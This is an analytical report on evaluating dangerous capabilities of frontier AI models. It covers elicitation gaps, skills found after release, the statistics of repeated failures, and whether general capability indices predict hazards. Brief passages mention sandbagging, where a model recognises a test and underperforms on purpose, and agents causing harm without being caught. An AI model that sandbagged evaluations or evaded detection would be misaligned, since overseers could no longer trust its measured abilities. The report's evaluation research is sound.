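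The safety margin also depends on failures having consequences. An agent that succeeds in one long attempt out of eight can keep trying if nobody notices the other seven. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes to examine both what a company's models can do and whether its internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. It also proposes to study whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.

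A test meant to show that a model has weak long-horizon autonomy has to include tasks that the model fails because it lacks the ability, and enough human completion times to estimate how long those tasks take people. If the model completes nearly every task, the result sets only a lower limit on its time horizon, but an argument that the model is incapable needs an upper limit. Evaluators also have to report how the result changes when they count cheating differently, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

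Finally, the measured horizon has to be short enough to allow for progress before the next test. Over six months, a horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months and 4.1-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so it should be no more than about a third of the length the harm requires at the slower rate and a quarter at the faster one. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, its successors would reach about 113 hours in six months at the slower rate and about 166 at the faster one. That might be enough for a 160-hour task, but it is far short of a 1,000-hour one. Testing every two months would limit the growth between tests to 1.4-fold or 1.6-fold.

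METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some models. On 2 September 2026, its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. During its investigation at Anthropic, METR learned of three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Any calculation of the safety margin has to start from the strongest model in use inside a company, so an outside estimate based on released models will overstate the margin.

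## Dangerous skills discovered after release

Outsiders can also underestimate a model they are free to use, because a test shows only what the model did on certain tasks with certain tools. Researchers have found dangerous skills in models that the public had already been using, in one case probably for most of a year.

### Capability and observed performance

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's observed performance in a particular test and its capability, meaning the best it could do with the right prompt, the right tools and enough attempts. Nobody can measure this gap exactly, because nobody can be sure they have found the best set-up.

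*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists the conditions a result depends on, including the exact model version, its settings, the tools it can use, the wording of the prompts and the budget for running it. Researchers often leave these details out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

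A success is therefore better evidence than a failure. A model that has built a working exploit once can build one, but a model that has never done so may still be able to. A dangerous skill can stay hidden for at least four reasons:

1. Nobody tested for it. Developers concentrate on the dangers they have already thought of, and outsiders have less time and money.
2. The test was too easy or too short, as METR's time-horizon tasks became for the strongest models.
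3. The budget was small. Mythos Preview was still getting further on AISI's cyber range as it approached its token limit.
4. Better tools or further training came later. Extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A model's score can depend on how many attempts it is allowed. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam averaged 27.9% over three attempts at each of ten multi-step biology tasks on a computer. Its average was 51.6% when only the best attempt at each task was counted. A user who can recognise the best of the three answers gets the higher score.

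Refusals can hide a skill too, because many tests count them as wrong answers. On another biology test, excluding Beam's refusals raised its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%, but the effect would be larger for a model that refuses more often. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for tests that still work when this happens, in their write-up of the research priorities agreed at an international meeting in Singapore.

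### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails all n attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening was (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out only those rates at which the result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains possible is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

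| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate not ruled out | Successes at that rate in 100,000 public attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 26,000 |
| 50 | 6% | about 5,800 |
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, though the true success rate may be zero in every row. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one test out of eighteen. After release, the public makes far more attempts than any tester could. To rule out a success rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

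A small test can easily miss a skill that a model shows only rarely. Anthropic gave two of its own models five attempts each at turning each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, succeeded in two. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail 92% of the time, and fifty would all fail 67% of the time. A tester who ran only ten or fifty attempts would probably have reported that Opus 4.6 lacked the skill. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, so neither figure is a success rate against a real browser.

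The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one task often aren't, so fifty failures against one target may be weak evidence about the next target.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. They developed the questions with 57 expert virologists, who drew on difficulties from their own experiments, and tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. For comparison, experts answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed.

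AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75%, o1 better than 89% and o3 better than 95%. The public could already use all five models. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so people may have had troubleshooting advice as good as a typical expert's for eleven months before anyone measured it. The delay was shorter if the testers used a later version of GPT-4o.

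The article, by people who took part in the research, claims that such models increase biological risk by orders of magnitude because hundreds of millions of people can use them. The test doesn't support a claim of that size. It measures the quality of advice, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with models did not complete the core tasks more often than beginners without them.

Specialists had also misjudged how soon AI would reach this level. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting-tournament records when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy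 of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The median expert had put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The risk now is not necessarily 1.5%, because the experts were answering a hypothetical question. Those who expected AI to match the top team in the 2030s may have pictured AI that was also much better at everything else.

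Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. Models had given good advice sooner than the forecasters expected, but that advice had not helped beginners in a laboratory as soon as they expected.

### A Linux flaw found with o3

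On 22 May 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI released o3, security researcher Heelan reported that the model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* explains that he used only OpenAI's public programming interface, with no tools or supporting software.

Heelan wanted to know how often o3 would find a flaw that he had already discovered by hand. He gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and ran the request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about.

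A small test would probably have missed this, because ten runs with the larger input would have had a 90% chance of not finding the known flaw. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result of zero in 100 is inconclusive, because it is compatible with a rate of about 3%, its successor's score.

Heelan himself chose the code and the type of flaw to look for, and he could tell the real discovery from the false reports, which he put at about fifty for every useful one. A novice with the same 100 reports would not have known which to believe. So anyone who could use o3 had access to the skill, but at first it was useful mainly to experts. Heelan concluded that the model would make such experts much more efficient.

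### Small models and the Mythos flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview along with some of the flaws it had found. Within days, the security company AISLE claimed that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models, most of them open-weight, the section of code containing a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight recognised it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully traced a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

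AISLE sells a system that uses AI to find and fix flaws, so it benefits from the conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. Critics also found weaknesses in its test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), points out that AISLE had already selected the code and that its OpenBSD prompt hinted at the cause of the flaw.

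Another critic noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after the developers had repaired it. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. At those rates, if one function in a hundred has a flaw, a scanner would raise about 67 alarms per hundred functions, only one of them real.

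Semgrep, which also sells software for finding flaws, tried to recreate the conditions that Mythos Preview had faced. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five public models the whole file instead of the relevant section, and none correctly identified either flaw in eight runs each. But in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security got a different result from two of the same models by having them review code in chunks. The table compares the results for the OpenBSD flaw.

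| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, only the function with the flaw | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc, review in chunks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the setup made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that Vidoc would succeed in all three of its runs and Semgrep in none of its eight whole-file runs. The companies may have counted successes differently, but the most likely explanation is an elicitation gap. Anyone who had seen only Semgrep's whole-file test would have underestimated Opus 4.6.

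Semgrep also made far fewer attempts than Anthropic, which ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. Eight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 31%, and a rate of 0.3% would give a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once in a thousand runs. The public models might therefore have found it with Anthropic's budget, though someone would have had to sort through the false alarms.

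AISLE's work on live software is better evidence than its replay of known flaws. The company reports using models from several developers to find more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects since mid-2025. In a reply to the forum post, Fort says AISLE found six flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, after Mythos Preview had found one. Public models were thus already good at recognising flaws when people or software narrowed the search.

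The evidence is weaker for writing exploits, which AISLE did not test. The forum post cites ExploitBench results in which Mythos Preview took full control using 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, against one or two for GPT-5.5. But Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos Preview 15th of 17 set-ups at finding one common type of flaw in web applications, behind an open-weight model. That ranking is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos Preview by a different method and had it look for many types of flaw at once.

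### Why open weights make late discovery irreversible

A developer that discovers a dangerous skill in a model running on its own computers can still filter requests, limit access or withdraw the model. AI Frontiers estimates that it can take months to decide which questions a model should refuse, collect examples and build the filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one.

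People can also keep improving an open-weight model for years by adding tools or training it further, so a test before release would have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. One developer says in its safety framework that it tries to account for the tools in "the current ecosystem". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer 25% for how it factors later enhancements into its tests, and called for more detail.

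Bengio and Kankanhalli's group estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a skill in a closed model goes unnoticed for eleven months, as GPT-4o's skill at virology advice may have, people may already be able to download an open-weight model with the same skill. By November 2026, open-weight models with that virology skill were available. Reflection AI tested open-weight models on the 107 questions of the virology test that have no images, and six of them scored between 50% and 56%, while experts scored 21.1%.

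In a trial before releasing Beam, Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish this, because no group worked without a model. It is also too small to rule out help for a minority. None of the ten Beam users got a high score, but the true rate among such users could still be as high as 26%. The trial is better suited to the company's other question, whether Beam adds to the risk from existing open-weight models. But if an earlier release contains a skill that nobody has noticed, a new model with the same skill passes that comparison.

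The Singapore group recommends that developers test how dangerous an open-weight model could become by retraining it for harm before release. It also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards.

Openness helps here because more people can look for hidden skills, but outsiders also measured GPT-4o's virology advice and found the Linux flaw through ordinary access to closed models. Late discovery does less lasting harm in software than in biology, because developers can repair a software flaw whichever model found it, and biology has no equivalent repair. In the forecasting study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also had to keep the strongest models' weights private and protect those models against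 jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

### Whether the surprises were predictable

Most of these discoveries followed a visible trend, and tests before release have caught the largest jumps in capability. If that is generally true, discovering skills after release is a smaller problem than these cases suggest.

The trend is real, but it gives a warning only to people who are already measuring the right skill. AI Frontiers says the virology results should not have been surprising, because models had been improving steadily across the sciences. Heelan's results also rise from older models to newer ones, from 0 to 3 to 8 in 100. But nobody could see these particular trends when the models came out, because the measurements didn't exist yet. The scores of five models on the virology test came out at once. Even the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed, who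 knew the field well, were wrong by years.

The evidence better supports the claim about the largest jumps. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking skills before release and withheld the model from the general public largely because of them. It reported that the model had written an exploit chaining four browser flaws to escape two layers of protection. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills and found them only because it tested for them. OpenAI also identified GPT-6 Astra's Critical hacking ability before release.

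Large jumps in capability are the easiest to catch. At Mythos Preview's success rate on the Firefox flaws, ten attempts would almost certainly have produced several exploits, whereas ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would probably have missed its weaker version of the skill. Testing before release therefore tends to miss skills that work only occasionally, or only with a set-up the testers didn't try. Nobody knows how many such skills remain undiscovered, so the known cases can't show how often testing succeeds.

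Rare successes matter most when each attempt takes little time and few resources, as in searching for software flaws. In a laboratory, each attempt may take days and use up materials, so if only three plans in a thousand work, they are almost worthless to someone who can't tell which three.

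## Whether general capability scores predict specific dangers

Testing every model for every dangerous skill is expensive, and even careful testers miss skills that models show only occasionally or only with the right tools. A general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would be a cheap substitute if dangerous skills rose with that score. Regulators could then examine the highest-scoring models closely and spend little time on the rest.

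How well a general capability score predicts danger depends on what the score is used for. Scores may track danger closely on average but still be a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive. They may be even worse at identifying a model that is far more dangerous than its score suggests.

### How Epoch AI's index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of them, partly because many newer benchmarks didn't exist when older models came out.

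To compare models that took different tests, Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the benchmark results, without using any model's release date, developer or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

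The table shows how the slope affects two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

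A benchmark gives little information about models far above or below its difficulty, because they all score close to 100% or 0%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The size of a point on Epoch's index depends partly on Epoch's modelling choices. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130.

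### Why scores on different tests correlate

A single number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

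Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for each improvement.

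A general score should predict dangerous skills well if the deep explanation is right, because those skills would then come with general progress whether or not a developer wants them. If the contingent explanation is right, those skills depend on what the developer chose to train, so two models with the same score may have very different dangerous skills.

Epoch looked for evidence with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of test scores that capture the most variance between models. The first combination captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was much weaker, gave high scores to models that were good at using computers and carrying out tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch considers this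 slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at maths.

Scores can also correlate because newer models are better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested this on 19 models and five benchmarks. One component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. It still explained 77% after the steady improvement over time was removed. A model that does better than expected for its release date in one subject therefore tends to do so in others too.

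The common factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following months, and 64% among models released after reasoning systems appeared in September 2024. But the last group contains only four models, and he says the data are too limited to confirm a second factor. When he pools all the models and adds them in order of release, the share falls only from 95.5% to 93.3%.

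### Hazard tests and general ability

These studies concern ordinary benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to dangerous knowledge. They gave 26 chat models general scores based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

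| Field of dangerous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper gives these figures with a minus sign because it counts ignorance of dangerous facts as safer. They are higher than the average correlation between two of the ordinary benchmarks (0.675), partly because a combination of 12 tests is less noisy than a single test. In 2024, a general score was a good guide to how much dangerous knowledge a model had.

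Ren and colleagues concluded that models' potential for weaponisation increases significantly as they become more capable. Their data support this for models' knowledge, but don't show whether the models could help anyone cause harm. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models that did well on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help with the core tasks. General capability scores also didn't predict how well a model's safeguards worked. Their correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

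Hacking provides evidence about skills as well as knowledge. AISI said in April 2026 that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and general ability had also risen greatly in that time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This partly supports the deep explanation, but finding a flaw in a program is close to writing and repairing programs. It is therefore weaker evidence that general training would produce a skill as far from coding as handling viruses.

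Morris and colleagues argue that a rise in the capability floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised skills develop more easily in a model that is already competent, but they don't test this. Even if they are right, a rising floor isn't enough to predict where the next spike will be. They warn that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by spikes, and recommend tracking both.

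### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose a hazard test, meaning a test of one dangerous skill, has a correlation of 0.9 with a general index. If we express both scores as standard deviations from the average model, the best prediction of a model's hazard score is 0.9 times its general score. Actual scores scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44

The general score explains 81% of the variance in hazard, but about one model in eight is more than half a standard deviation above its predicted hazard. Among 50 models, the one furthest above its prediction would typically exceed it by about one standard deviation. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations that Epoch AI reports.

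| Correlation | Where it comes from | Scatter around the prediction | Models over half a standard deviation above prediction | Typical largest exception among 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Index and its best-matching benchmark | 0.28 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | Index and its median benchmark | 0.44 | 13% | 1.0 |
| 0.73 | Median pair of benchmarks | 0.68 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 0.46 | Index and its worst-matching benchmark | 0.89 | 29% | 2.0 |

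These numbers are approximate, because the calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions and Epoch's figures are rank correlations. The benchmarks' correlations with the index are also probably higher than a new hazard test's would be, since Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

Suppose the models' index scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the index rises by 15 points a year, roughly its recent pace. A model one standard deviation above its predicted hazard is then as dangerous as we would expect a model about 11 points higher on the index to be, so its dangerous skill has arrived about nine months early. If the standard deviation of the index scores were 20 points, the skill would have arrived about a year and a half early.

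High correlations also depend on comparing very different models. Epoch points out that almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models released years apart, citing METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The models in Ren and colleagues' sample also varied widely in size, from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models of 2024.

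A regulator usually wants to compare the newest models with one another. If their general scores are spread only a third as widely as in the full sample, the same relationship between ability and hazard gives a correlation of 0.57 instead of 0.9. The scatter is still 0.44, but differences in general ability now account for a spread of only 0.3, so more of the difference in hazard among these models comes from things the general score doesn't measure.

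Some of the most important exceptions don't appear on the scale. The genome language models that designed working viruses can't answer a question in English, so they could hardly get the four middling scores Epoch requires. Morris and colleagues expect that a model with a very low floor is unlikely to affect society much, even with substantial strengths. That is plausible for a model working alone, but in the phage experiment biologists did everything the genome models couldn't.

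### Predicting when a danger arrives

To predict a date from the index, a forecaster has to know how difficult the dangerous task is on the same scale. Epoch's formula could place a hazard test on that scale like any other benchmark, but only after some models have begun to pass it. Suppose the best model scores 1%. If the test has ARC-AGI's slope, models will reach 50% after another 22 points, which takes about 18 months at 15 points a year. If it has WeirdML's slope, they will need another 57 points, which takes nearly four years. Nobody can estimate the slope well until several models have partial scores.

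*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. The method could detect a broad acceleration, but a jump in one skill would hardly change a score based on 41 benchmarks.

In 2026, Epoch's general capability index rose at close to its usual rate even though models' hacking ability jumped. The index went from 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the period since September 2024. Meanwhile, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend in the length of hacking task that models could complete, even though AISI had already revised that trend upwards.

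The contrast between hacking and general ability is uncertain, because Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview also made a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many ordinary benchmarks. Its general ability may have jumped too, even though the index was close to its trend by the time of Astra. The two measures also use different units. A steady rise in index points doesn't mean that ability grows steadily, and AISI's estimates for the newest models rest on very few long tasks. The evidence shows that the general index gave no clear warning, but not exactly how far hacking moved ahead of other abilities.

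Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths. The software index is probably a better guide to hacking than the general one, since Anthropic's coding training also produced hacking skills. No equivalent index exists for persuasion or laboratory advice.

The same problem affects estimates of when anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous skill. AISI estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but warns against extending this estimate to other skills. Even within hacking, the lag is longer for complete attacks than for single tasks. A government that applied a general lag to virology could be months too early or too late.

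### Computing-power thresholds and domain thresholds

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of general ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it and reducing its risks. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

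The 2024 correlations give some support to rules based on computing power, which tracked dangerous knowledge about as well as the general score did. Developers can also calculate computing power before training ends, a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on a test, and the rules cover models with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

However, a computing-power threshold misses at least four things:

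- Specialised models. A genome model falls outside the rule if it isn't general-purpose, however much computing power its training used.
- Cheap improvements, such as the extra training that made a small model much more persuasive.
- Computing power that people spend after training, such as a larger token budget for an attack.
- Better training methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations needs about a ninth as many two years later, which puts it well below the line.

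The threshold also has the opposite fault of covering many models that add no particular danger.

Most AI companies set separate thresholds for each kind of danger, as OpenAI does for hacking and Anthropic does for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several companies' hacking thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

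| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: take over a well-protected company network automatically, find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them, or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |

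These thresholds are much closer to the harm. A company that applied one properly would notice a model with unusual hacking skill even if its general score were ordinary. CSIS similarly argues that as models become more intelligent, they do not become more dangerous at the same rate in every field.

The thresholds depend on tests, though, and a company can only test for dangers it has listed. OpenAI's list, for example, no longer has a separate category for persuasion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" have no agreed meaning, so developers must use their own judgement. It says the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally say little about skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm. It also does not settle how to count a small amount of help given to thousands of novices.

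A domain threshold in a company's own framework also applies only to that company. A university laboratory that trains a genome model usually has no such framework, and the EU's threshold doesn't cover the laboratory's model either if the model isn't general-purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the approaches by first using computing power to pick out the models that deserve attention, then having testers compare each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. But testers would never examine the models excluded in the first step. Suppose regulators test only models whose general score is more than one standard deviation above average. If general ability and hazard correlate at 0.9, the regulators miss about 8% of the models whose hazard is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of 0.73, they miss about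 29%.

Regulators can reduce these misses by adding other reasons to test a model, such as its training data, its tools or an unusual result on one benchmark. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, in forecasting AI progress, combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. An American executive order of October 2023 took training data into account by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but setting the limit at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
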